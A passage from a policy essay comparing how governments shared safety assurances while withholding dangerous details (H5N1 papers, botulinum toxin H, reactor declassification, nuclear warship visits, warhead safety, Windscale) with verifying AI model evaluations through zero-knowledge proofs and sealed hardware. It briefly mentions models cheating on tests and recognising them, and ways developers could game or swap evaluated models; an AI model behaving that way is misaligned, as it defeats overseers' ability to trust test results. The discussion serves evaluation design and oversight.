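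The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no legal power to stop publication, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board considered the conclusions valuable by themselves because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals.

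The board wanted scientists and health officials who needed the details to get them privately. According to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), *Science* made this a condition of leaving the details out, and asked the US government for a written plan to give the information to all responsible scientists who requested it for their work.

No such plan appeared. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization ended with a call for full publication, and in March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It now voted unanimously to recommend publishing all of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

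The board's main explanation was that most members no longer thought the mutations produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them might make other countries less willing to cooperate.

Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp another reason. "They couldn't make redaction work," Berns said, because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. In its findings, which partly support this account, the board called for a secure way to share sensitive research with people who need it and mentioned unresolved legal questions. The majority might have changed its mind anyway, since the new data were reassuring, but the original plan could not be carried out without a channel for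 sharing the details.

All six dissenters also wanted such a channel. But they believed Fouchier's paper would help somebody misuse the virus in the near future and, unlike the majority, they doubted that health officials could do much with the details. They argued that existing surveillance was not good enough to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

Governments that receive an AI safety verdict also differ in whether they need the details. A government deciding whether to admit a model needs to know whether it is safe, but not how it could help someone cause harm. A government protecting its hospitals from hackers needs to know which software the model can break into, just as a health ministry needs to know which mutations to look for. If the assessor's government plans to send such details only to people who need them, it has to set up a channel before it has a result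 to share. In 2012 the board was still trying to devise one while two finished papers waited at the journals.

### A toxin that antitoxin seemed unable to stop

In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin, which they called type H, from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and doctors treat patients with antitoxins. Antitoxins existed for all seven known types, but the researchers found that none of the available ones stopped the new toxin. After consulting several government agencies, they withheld the gene sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before a treatment existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must publish such sequences.

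KRCU Public Radio (2014) reported that the announcement was alarming and that nobody else could check it. The journalist Helen Branswell reported that Fouchier, whose own flu paper had caused a similar dispute, argued that laboratories elsewhere would not be able to recognise the new strain from the published papers if they came across it.

Other laboratories eventually got the strain itself, under the US rules for handling dangerous organisms. In June 2015 a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that existing antitoxins blocked the toxin completely. The lead author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the Californian team had used an older and weaker antitoxin, according to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and an antitoxin against one of them, type A, worked on it.

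That result came from a strain that also makes a second toxin, type B, which complicates the test. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* describes a later test of the new toxin alone, in nerve cells and in mice. Antibodies against type A again neutralised it completely.

The original warning had some basis, though. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the dispute, reports that antitoxins are between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against the new toxin than against the standard toxins. The first study had also found some protection at high doses. So the claim that existing antitoxin fails was wrong, but a doctor might need much more of it than usual.

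Withholding the sequence seems to have slowed the correction. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the Californian researchers for acting responsibly but thought they could have shared the sequence confidentially. Instead, other scientists had to work it out again. CIDRAP reports that Keim also wanted other laboratories to receive the strain sooner. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold sensitive data, perhaps with a date for releasing it. He worried that researchers might otherwise cite security to keep information from competitors.

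If an AI model fails a danger test, a government might warn others but withhold the evidence, much as the Californian researchers did. The recipient of the warning would be right to take precautions, because a fail usually means danger. But if the assessor had made a mistake, the recipient might restrict a useful model for a year or more before anybody found out. The botulinum error was discovered because independent laboratories could test the strain itself, without needing the original team's notes.

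### Proving an AI test result

A developer could use the same method for a model that Google used for its circuit. It would publish a hash of the model's weights, run an agreed test, and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that hash scored below a given mark. The recipient would learn that the score was below the mark without learning the score itself.

Researchers have built most of the parts. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a developer can prove that a model with a published hash produced a particular answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system that proves that a model with hidden weights achieves a claimed score on a public set of texts. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) includes a tool that proves a benchmark score was calculated correctly, without revealing the model's answers.

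These proofs are still slow to produce for long tests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that they take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds to prove each token. Where a comparison is available, they are roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof. Checking a finished proof takes a few seconds at most.

At those rates, a test of 100 questions with answers of 1,000 tokens each would take between half an hour and 25 hours to prove. That is no obstacle to a government. But the AI Security Institute's hacking tests allowed 50 million tokens, and a single attempt of that length would take between 12 days and 17 months to prove on one machine. The developer would also have to prove what happened on the practice computer the model was attacking.

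The time these proofs take is falling quickly. The system in *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than one from 2024, partly because it runs on better hardware. *Sable*'s proofs aren't zero-knowledge yet, but *Sable* cites another new system, FlashProve, that is similarly fast and does hide the model.

This kind of proof could not verify a human trial, however much computing power was available. It could cover a model's answers to questions about soufflés, but not whether 120 novices really tried to bake them.

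### Testing a model in a sealed environment

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't look inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Attestable Audits*. The developer submits an encrypted model and the auditor submits an encrypted test. The chip runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs a statement that links that result to hashes of the model and the test. The system could easily release only a pass or a fail instead of the overall result.

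The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

The prototype also shows how a genuine result can mislead. The protected environment had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the full model scored 58.9% under somewhat different settings. If the danger threshold had been 55%, the signed result would have been a pass, even though the full model scored above the threshold. A recipient would therefore have to insist that the hash belong to the full model.

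Other trials have used protected graphics processors. Anthropic and the UK's institute tested them in 2024 using only public material, including the 2019 model GPT-2. In August 2026, Google announced the first trial in which both a company's model and the test questions were secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a lightweight Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the evaluators as AVERI, an auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The announcement gives no costs. The US testing centre, CAISI, is working with OpenMined on similar methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop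 Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

The trial ran in Google's own cloud. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would want to know how far the protection depends on the company whose model is under test. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker. They suggest running the same test on chips from several makers so that a recipient can choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the model or the questions.

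### What such a proof would leave open

Google's claim was unusually well suited to a proof because point addition has a correct answer, so checking whether a circuit gives that answer tests the right thing. "Safe" has no equally clear definition. Even if the Californian team had proved cryptographically that its antitoxin didn't save the mice, its conclusion about existing antitoxins would still have been wrong. An AI test can likewise produce a true result that supports a wrong conclusion if its questions have little to do with what someone trying to misuse the model would need.

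A proof also can't show that the assessor tried hard enough. Qwen3.5-4B's school maths score depended heavily on the token limit, so a developer could have produced a valid proof of either the low score or the high one. The developer could include the token limit and the number of attempts in the statement it proves, which would let a recipient notice an absurd setting, but it couldn't prove that no better prompt exists.

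Models cheat on tests and sometimes recognise them, and hiding the answers makes this harder to catch. Assessors catch it mostly by reading transcripts, which nobody will have done if the sealed environment releases only a pass. The evaluators in Google's trial avoided this problem because they could see the answers and only Google could not. A foreign recipient would have to take the evaluators' word for what the answers contained.

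A developer could also keep repeating the test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose the danger threshold is 85% and a model passes if it gets 78 or fewer out of 100 questions right. A model whose true success rate is exactly 85% has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the developer could secretly repeat the test with 20 different sets of questions, it would have a 55% chance of passing at least once and could publish only that proof. Google ruled this out by using thousands of tests, but few assessors have thousands of good questions about weapons. Instead, after the developer publishes the hash, the recipient could choose the random number that selects the questions and allow only one attempt.

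Finally, the result applies only to the model with the published hash. The developer could test one model and give its customers another. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes research that aims to let a user or auditor check that the running model is the one evaluators tested. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that ties each answer to a specific set of weights. Schnabl and colleagues already do this on a small scale by using the sealed environment to serve users as well as to run tests, and attaching a signed statement to every reply. With this method, the developer would pay the extra cost for as long as the model is in use, and any update to the weights would change the hash and require a new test.

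## How reactor safety was separated from weapons data

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made nearly all knowledge of atomic energy secret, including how to run a power station. Ten years later, the US government let anyone read how to design a civil reactor and assess its safety, but it kept its warship reactors and most of its bomb designs secret. Foreign governments therefore had to decide whether to let nuclear-powered US warships into port based on little more than American assurances that the reactors were safe.

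### One secret for bombs and power stations

Congress put the information into a new legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb or a reactor), and using that material to generate power. It was "born classified", meaning it was secret as soon as it existed, without any official having to decide so. Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, that someone without a security clearance could make a discovery and then have no right to possess it.

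The Act's first draft, from December 1945, was narrower. It would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found the two hard to separate, and news of Soviet espionage in early 1946 made them more cautious. They decided that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable. The final Act barred the government from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

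Scientists on the wartime bomb project had already tried to separate what could be published from what should stay secret. The Smyth Report was the official account of the project, released days after the bombing of Hiroshima. It could include a fact with a real bearing on the bomb only if a team of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Google's circuit would probably have passed that test, since outsiders matched it in two months.

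Quist counts the Hiroshima bomb as the first declassification because it revealed that atomic bombs work, and the Nagasaki bomb as the second because it revealed that plutonium works in them. No secrecy rule could protect either fact after that.

### Releasing the reactor data

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, released reactor data gradually. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present (RDD-7)*, by 1950 the AEC was sorting reactors into three classes. It released everything needed to build and run a few simple research reactors in the United States, Britain and Canada. It released only some features of other research reactors, because they shared useful features with the third class, the more sensitive reactors that made plutonium, generated power or drove vehicles.

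Congress rewrote the law in 1954, mainly because American companies wanted to build power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civil technology with friendly countries. The definition of Restricted Data stayed almost the same, but the test for releasing it changed. Previously, the AEC could release data only if it found that publication would not adversely affect national security, which is hard to establish for almost any technical fact. From 1954 it could release data that posed no "undue risk", and it had to keep looking for data that met the new test. Congress also implicitly accepted that some countries might use American reactors to make weapons.

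The AEC agreed with Britain and Canada, which held many of the same wartime secrets, on what to release. Much of what American scientists presented at the United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in August 1955, was released under that agreement. Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might help industry. They released 10,916, moved 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy and left the rest unchanged.

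In 1956 the AEC released all the information needed to design, build and run civil power reactors, except information that applied mainly to military propulsion, plutonium production and the Army's portable reactors. Quist cites an official estimate that all information about civil nuclear power was public by 1959, while about half of the information about weapons technology was public by 1993.

Releasing data by subject worked better than sorting documents in a hurry. In early 1973, about 25 people at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, roughly one a minute per person, and declassified 234,315 of them. Congress's auditors later reported that 6% of the laboratory's declassifications that year were mistakes. In 1978 a member of the public found a report with significant weapon design information in the open section of the laboratory's library. An AI institute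 that tried to clear thousands of test transcripts one by one would risk similar mistakes.

### A safety case without weapons data

Loss of coolant shows how completely a civil safety case can do without bomb designs. Suppose a pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor and the water that carries away the heat escapes. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, go on giving off heat. A standard approximation for this heat is

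P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the reactor's heat output at full power, t is the number of seconds since it shut down, and T is the number of seconds it had been running before that.

One hour after shutdown, a large reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year would still produce about 30 megawatts, and after a day about 13 megawatts. Thirty megawatts can boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second, so the emergency pumps must be able to replace at least that much an hour after shutdown, and more in the first few minutes. The designer then shows that the pumps can do this, that a spare starts if one fails, and that generators can run the pumps if the power goes out.

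The designer also has to consider what happens if all of this fails. The fuel melts and releases fission products into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Some leak out, and the wind carries them to people nearby. The dose they receive depends on the reactor's power, how fast the containment leaks and the weather. A foreign engineer with these figures can check every step of the calculation without knowing how a bomb compresses its plutonium or how large an explosion it makes.

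The separation was easier because bombs depend on fast neutrons, while ordinary water-cooled reactors run mainly on slow ones. When the AEC released most of its data on the Army's portable reactors in 1955, it held back how uranium-235 behaves with neutrons above a certain energy. Designers of ordinary reactors could mostly manage without that data.

The danger from a civil reactor is a leak of radioactive material, while the secret was how to build a weapon. With AI, the danger and the secret can be the same. For example, if a government fears that a model can find flaws in hospital software, that ability is both. The reactor precedent therefore applies better to claims about safeguards, security and procedures than to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

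### Where reactors and bombs overlap

The separation was incomplete even for reactors. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3% to 5% and bombs usually need about 90%, but the same kind of machine can enrich uranium to either level. Enrichment technology therefore stayed much more secret than reactor technology. In the 1960s, four private companies stopped their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges at the AEC's request.

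In 1967, the AEC adopted a threshold for classifying research on newer enrichment methods. Research could stay open until a method had "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of bomb-usable material, after which all further work was secret by default. When publications on a promising method stopped, anyone following the field could guess why, much as a reader can when a developer suddenly leaves virology out of a safety report.

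Plutonium is a harder problem because a figure needed for a safety case can also reveal a military capability. A reactor's power determines both how much heat its fuel gives off after an accident and how much plutonium the reactor makes. By a common rule of thumb, a reactor designed to make plutonium produces a little under a gram of it per megawatt-day of heat. Running at 2,000 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make about half a tonne annually. The AEC didn't release the nominal power of its Savannah River reactors, which made material for weapons, until 1968.

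Pollution figures could also reveal weapons data. Dissolving used fuel to extract plutonium releases krypton and xenon, so the amount of gas is a clue to the amount of plutonium. Figures for gas releases from the government's Hanford plutonium site were therefore of interest to Soviet intelligence as well as to people living nearby. The government declassified the early release figures only in 1989, along with the production figures for 1944 to 1960.

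Civil power stations also had security secrets. As early as 1953, the AEC released details of a test reactor's external cooling system but left out the points where a saboteur could do most damage. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating civil reactors, wanted to protect similar details about private plants, such as their security measures and the location of vital equipment. The NRC couldn't classify this information in the usual way because it didn't belong to the government. In 1980 Congress gave the NRC a special power to stop its disclosure.

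Legislators argued over how much danger the NRC should have to show before withholding information. Letting it withhold anything that "could have" a significant adverse effect would not have required it to show even a slight probability of harm, while requiring that harm be "likely" would have meant showing that the odds were better than even. Congress settled on harm that "could reasonably be expected". The power to withhold covers security details, so it gives the NRC no grounds to withhold a cooling calculation. An AI institute could use a similar test to decide which parts of a safety case to withhold.

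### Warships that no host may inspect

Navies wanted more secrecy than power companies did. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes a review in which a US committee concluded that all but a few of the classified technical topics should stay classified. The details could help an enemy exploit a weakness in a ship's reactor or build a better one. But American nuclear-powered ships visit foreign ports, some in large cities, and their hosts want to know that the reactors are safe.

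The United States answered with a standard statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Visits to Japan of U.S. Nuclear-Powered Submarines (SSN's)* (1964) includes the version that Japan received in August 1964, in which the US government gives several assurances:

- The AEC and a statutory committee of reactor safety advisers review the safety of the design, the crew's training and the operating procedures.
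- Crews follow the same precautions as in American ports.
- Ships discharge nothing that would measurably increase background radioactivity.
- The United States tells the host immediately about any reactor accident and makes a disabled ship safe.
- The host may take whatever radiation measurements it likes near the ship.

The statement also rules out giving hosts any technical information about a ship's design or operation, or letting anyone aboard to obtain it. Host-country officials may make the customary courtesy visits.

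The United States comes close to asking host countries to accept its nuclear-powered warships on its conclusion alone that they are safe, but it also tells them who reviewed the reactors, what the reviewers examined and what it will do if something goes wrong. American diplomats told Japan that nuclear-powered warships had made more than 100 foreign visits without incident, and that hosts had accepted all of them "solely on the basis of U.S. assurances".

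Civil ships got different treatment. In June 1964 the UK Foreign Office (1964) proposed to the US ambassador an agreement on the conditions under which the *Savannah*, an American nuclear-powered merchant ship, could use British ports. The US embassy in Tokyo suggested negotiating a visit by the *Savannah* before one by a nuclear-powered surface warship, because this would set a useful precedent with the Japanese public (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Japan to the Department of State*, 1965).

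### Japan asks for more

Japan took 19 months to agree to the first submarine visits. After the US ambassador raised the subject in January 1963, the Japanese government consulted its atomic energy commission and repeatedly sent questions to Washington. The answers the United States compiled in August 1964 contained no design data but went well beyond the standard statement. The United States said that submarines would normally shut down their reactors soon after mooring, and that the navy didn't plan to refuel them or repair their power plants in Japan. American health officials had found no effect on background radioactivity in ports that submarines used heavily. Japan also received a navy report on how the ships disposed of radioactive waste.

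In 2006 the US government went further, because it wanted to base an aircraft carrier, the *George Washington*, at Yokosuka on Tokyo Bay. Its *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety* describes four barriers between the radioactivity and the sea: the solid metal fuel, a welded cooling system, the reactor compartment and the hull. The fuel can withstand shocks of more than 50 times the force of gravity. Naturally circulating water can cool the reactor after shutdown without electric power. Naval reactors are also much smaller than civil ones and mostly run far below full power. The US government estimated that the radioactivity that could escape from a ship in port was less than about 1% of the amount for a typical commercial reactor.

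The fact sheet also gives the conclusions of the navy's accident studies, but not the studies themselves. The US government said that nobody outside the base would need to take shelter, even in a severe accident. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese campaign group, predicted that a meltdown on the ship would kill 200,000 to 300,000 people through cancer, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Concerns remain about nuclear-powered aircraft carrier*. Without the navy's calculations, residents had no good way to find out why the two estimates differed so much.

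DefenceTalk's *Japanese city could accept US nuclear ship* (2006) reported that the fact sheet had nevertheless impressed Yokosuka's mayor, who was leaning towards dropping his objections. The city also increased its radiation monitoring sites near the base from four to ten.

Measurements in port can miss a leak. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan gives U.S. ship mixed reception* reported that a submarine, the *Houston*, had leaked radioactive material during stops at Sasebo and Okinawa between 2006 and 2008. The navy found the leak only when the submarine was in dry dock. A leak that port monitors miss is unlikely to be large, but American policy was to discharge no radioactive liquid within 12 miles of shore. The Japanese government formally protested.

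### Australia assumes the worst

Australia also accepts the American assurances, but it plans for an accident that the United States considers almost impossible. *The 2000 Reference Accident Used to Assess the Suitability of Australian Ports* (2000), by Australia's radiation safety regulator, ARPANSA, assumes that all the fuel in a visiting ship's reactor melts. ARPANSA calculated how much radioactive material would leak out, where the wind would take it and how far from the ship people would need protection. Australia approves a berth only after considering how this accident would affect people nearby.

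| Ship | Immediate evacuation: 1975 estimate | Immediate evacuation: 2000 estimate | Possible sheltering downwind: 1975 estimate | Possible sheltering downwind: 2000 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, removed from port within 24 hours | 600 m | 600 m | 2.2 km | 1.4 km |
| *Nimitz*-class aircraft carrier, removed within 2 hours | 600 m | 800 m | 3.5 km | 1.9 km |

The Australian Department of Defence's *Visits to Australia by Nuclear-Powered Warships* (2023) sets out the other conditions. The host port needs a radiation monitoring team and an emergency plan for any visit longer than two hours. Nobody may handle nuclear fuel during a visit, and ARPANSA analyses samples from the sea afterwards. It must be possible to move the ship away quickly after a reactor accident, and the visiting country must accept liability for one.

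ARPANSA calls its scenario an upper bound on the risk, but that depends on the containment staying intact. The shelter zones shrank in 2000 partly because ARPANSA took account of a second layer of containment and used a better model of how fission products spread. A host that can't inspect the ship can't check for itself how well either layer would hold. A Senate committee accepted the approach in 1989, and Lloyd's Register's *Reference accident review report* (2020) reviewed the scenario again for ARPANSA and its Norwegian counterpart. But the Medical Association for Prevention of War complains in *Nuclear Powered Submarines* (2023) that it is difficult to say how safe naval reactors are because governments keep most information about them classified.

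A government that receives a safety verdict on an AI model could likewise assume the worst about the model's capabilities and allow the model only with safeguards strong enough for that case. The rule about moving the ship would be harder to copy. A government can block access to a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it can't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

### New Zealand says no

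New Zealand banned nuclear-powered ships by law in 1987. The same law lets the prime minister admit a foreign warship if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, but it makes no such exception for nuclear-powered ships, however good the assurances. The dispute with the United States had begun over weapons, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried them, so New Zealand couldn't get even a yes-or-no answer.

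A government-appointed committee then studied the reactors and concluded in 1992 that visits by American and British nuclear-powered ships would be safe and that the chance of a harmful release was remote. New Zealand still kept the ban, which many New Zealanders supported not only for safety reasons but also as a statement against nuclear weapons.

The committee heard from people who distrusted the American assurances. Peter Wills, a New Zealand academic, gave it the US Navy's internal instructions for reporting reactor accidents, which the navy had marked as not releasable to foreigners. Wills argued that the instructions made the standard statement meaningless, according to *US nuclear ships may conceal accidents* in the Australian newspaper Green Left. The newspaper also reported that the US government refused to release the statement to the public. Japan had published its version of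 the statement in 1964.

### What made the promise acceptable

The ships' operating record gave hosts a reason to believe the American verdict without seeing design data. By 2006 the US Navy had run reactors for more than 5,700 reactor-years without a reactor accident, by its own definition. If accidents happen at random, a record that long shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,900 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors could still have an accident every 19 years, so the record is reassuring but doesn't establish everything the navy claimed. This evidence also depends on the navy reporting its accidents honestly.

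A new AI model has no record like this. Its developer may have released ten earlier models without a disaster, but the new one may be able to do things that none of them could. Naval reactors changed more slowly, and all those in service in 2006 were of the same basic type.

Another reason for confidence was that people outside the navy had seen the secret details. After the NRC was created, its staff and the advisory committee reviewed each reactor design and concluded that the ships posed no undue risk to the public. The reviewers worked for the same government as the navy, so a suspicious host might not consider them independent. But the ships also used about 70 American ports, and the United States promised the same precautions abroad as at home, so a mistake about the risk would endanger Americans too.

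The United States backed its safety assurance with promises of compensation. In 1964 it told Japan that, where the two countries' existing agreement on American forces didn't apply, military departments could pay claims of up to $15,000 under one law and the navy could pay up to $1 million under another. Larger claims could go to Congress. By 2006 the United States could pay without proof of fault, and the law set no limit on the total. Compensation can't undo a meltdown, but it attaches a financial penalty to a false assurance, which a safety verdict alone doesn't do.

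The alliance probably mattered at least as much as any of this. The United States told Japan that American submarines already had a right of entry under their security arrangements, and that it was discussing the matter because it knew the public was worried. Japan's government agreed that the treaty covered the visits. Japan could not have refused without consequences, so its consent is weaker evidence that the safety assurance was convincing. Australia describes its policy as applying to the ships of "friendly nations", and there is little reason to think either country would have admitted a Soviet submarine on the same terms.

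Finally, hosts could take their own measurements. A host could test harbour water for radioactivity and detect leaks without learning much about how the reactor worked, so the United States could allow the tests freely. An equivalent for AI is harder to find. Harmful use of a model leaves no single substance to sample, and a hospital that recovers from a cyberattack may never learn whether the attackers used a model.

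## Nuclear cases where safety and secrecy could not be separated

Nobody can check that a nuclear warhead won't explode by accident without learning about its design, because the evidence is largely about the design. A host port, by contrast, can test its water without learning how a visiting warship's reactor works. Officials have also withheld information about accidents that had little to do with weapons design, because the accidents happened in a weapons programme or at a navy supplier. Examples are a fire in Britain in 1957, a reactor accident near Leningrad in 1975 and a uranium spill in Tennessee in 2006.

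### Why a warhead's safety case needs its design

A nuclear warhead contains ordinary high explosive as well as uranium or plutonium. A fire, a fall or a plane crash could set off the explosive. Under the American standard, called one-point safety, if the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

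Testing alone can't establish a probability that low. By the same arithmetic as for planted models, an assessor who knew nothing about the design would have to set off about three million warheads without a failure. Designers instead calculate how the explosive would move the metal and whether a chain reaction would grow, then check the calculation with a few experiments. The calculation uses much of the same design data as one that predicts the bomb's yield when it is fired on purpose.

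A stray electrical signal, from lightning or damaged wiring, could also reach the firing system. Designers guard against this with switches that stay open until they receive a particular signal, and with parts that fail early in a fire so that the weapon is disabled before the switches fail. A reviewer would need to know how these parts work and how much heat each can withstand, and the same information would help a thief bypass them.

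A government could announce that its warhead meets the one-in-a-million safety standard without revealing the design, but another government couldn't check the claim without seeing the design.

### Locks for the Soviet Union

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech.

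In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States tried to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, including attempts that failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides as two factors in Ding's explanation. A country can share a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, in a speech. Sharing a more complex device requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, and each side risks exposing sensitive information about its weapons. They will do this only if they already trust each other a good deal.

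In the 1990s China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design. Ding's explanation fits this refusal well, because the idea of a lock was no secret by then and any help left to give was sensitive.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, draws lessons for AI from the Soviet case. RAND argues that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer, and that earlier contact between technical experts can make later cooperation possible. But it warns that help with AI safety might advance China's AI capabilities, and therefore thinks it may be safer to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting than technical matters.

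### Hints for France

The United States gave France more help than it gave the Soviet Union, but much of it was indirect. In 1989 the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the Nixon administration had secretly shared information with France on ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons technology and weapons safety. Ullman dated the programme to 1973, but according to History News Network, declassified papers show that it began in 1970–71.

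A 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act had, by implication, limited American nuclear weapons cooperation to Britain. American officials got around this with "negative guidance", which History News Network compares to the game of 20 questions. French scientists described what they were doing, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the wrong track. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* reports that the American papers confirm the practice, which former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had mentioned in his 1991 memoirs.

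Yes-or-no answers about a weapon design can be useful even if nobody hands over the design itself. The answers to twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among about a million. Verdicts on AI models could reveal information in the same way if the recipient chose what to test. A foreign developer who submitted 20 slightly different models to an assessor could learn which changes in training push a model over a danger threshold. The assessor could prevent this by limiting how many versions of a model it tests for each developer.

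Safety talks and military assistance were also hard to separate. In *Guidance on Nuclear Weapons Safety Talks with French* (Handyside, 1972), an American official told a colleague how to talk to a British diplomat about the nuclear assistance to France. Two years later, *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh, 1974), a memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, summarised both the missile assistance and the safety talks and suggested how to expand the assistance.

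Accounts differ on how far the Americans kept to their own limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, Ullman thought the exchange broke the law, but the White House denied this and said the cooperation was confidential, not covert. Ullman conceded that officials had been careful to obey existing restrictions on disclosing certain types of information, but the people he interviewed admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch. Ding's point about trust applies here too, because a government that lets its experts work with another country's can't supervise every conversation.

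### The Windscale fire

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs. Operators had been carrying out a Wigner release, a routine heating of the reactor's graphite to release energy that had built up in it. Daxue Sun writes that when the inquiry asked an operator about the decision to heat the reactor a second time, the operator replied that they had done this several times before "with no serious ill effects."

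Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's bomb, chaired the inquiry. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not publish its full report, which stayed closed until 1988. Parliament and the public got what Macmillan called "a less technical version", also prepared by Penney's committee, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of parliamentary debates.

Macmillan had diplomatic and military reasons for withholding the Penney report. Sun writes that he had just restored good relations with Washington after the Suez crisis, and that the report linked the fire to making material for a megaton bomb. Britain wanted American nuclear cooperation, which Congress allowed the following year. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, adds that Macmillan thought complete openness would endanger national security, and that the government feared losing public confidence in the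 nuclear programme. Macmillan wrote at the time, "How are we to deal with Sir William Penney's report", which shows that publication was a dilemma but not which of these reasons mattered most.

The published version did explain the cause of the fire, and Macmillan asked Sir Alexander Fleck to chair three committees on the technical and organisational lessons. An annex to the published version explained why such a fire couldn't happen in the civil power stations then under construction. One MP pointed out how much Britain's reactor exports depended on that claim. Foreign buyers could read the reasons for it, so in that respect they had more information than someone who is told only that an AI model is safe.

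Independence was a bigger problem. According to Hansard, an MP had asked on 29 October for another inquiry under somebody less closely involved than Penney with "the security side and the work". When another MP asked in November for a completely independent committee, Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another. A government that wants outsiders to check a classified AI test may have the same difficulty if most qualified people work for the developers or the government.

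Macmillan told Parliament there was no evidence that the fire had significantly harmed anyone. Bellona reports that official estimates of the health effects took 25 years to appear. In 1982 Britain's radiation protection board estimated that the fire had caused 32 deaths and at least 260 cancers. Secrecy over Penney's report may not explain the whole delay, because the White Paper included a report on protecting workers and the public, with comments from an independent medical committee.

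### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The Leningrad and Chernobyl power stations used a Soviet reactor called the RBMK. In an RBMK, water cools the fuel and absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer, so when more water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil still more water. This feedback gets stronger as operators pull control rods out of the reactor.

In November 1975 an operator at Leningrad disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down. The operators were under pressure to produce electricity, so they tried to restart the reactor quickly and pulled out almost all the control rods. One part of the reactor overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped into the surrounding area. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs these events mainly from memoirs.

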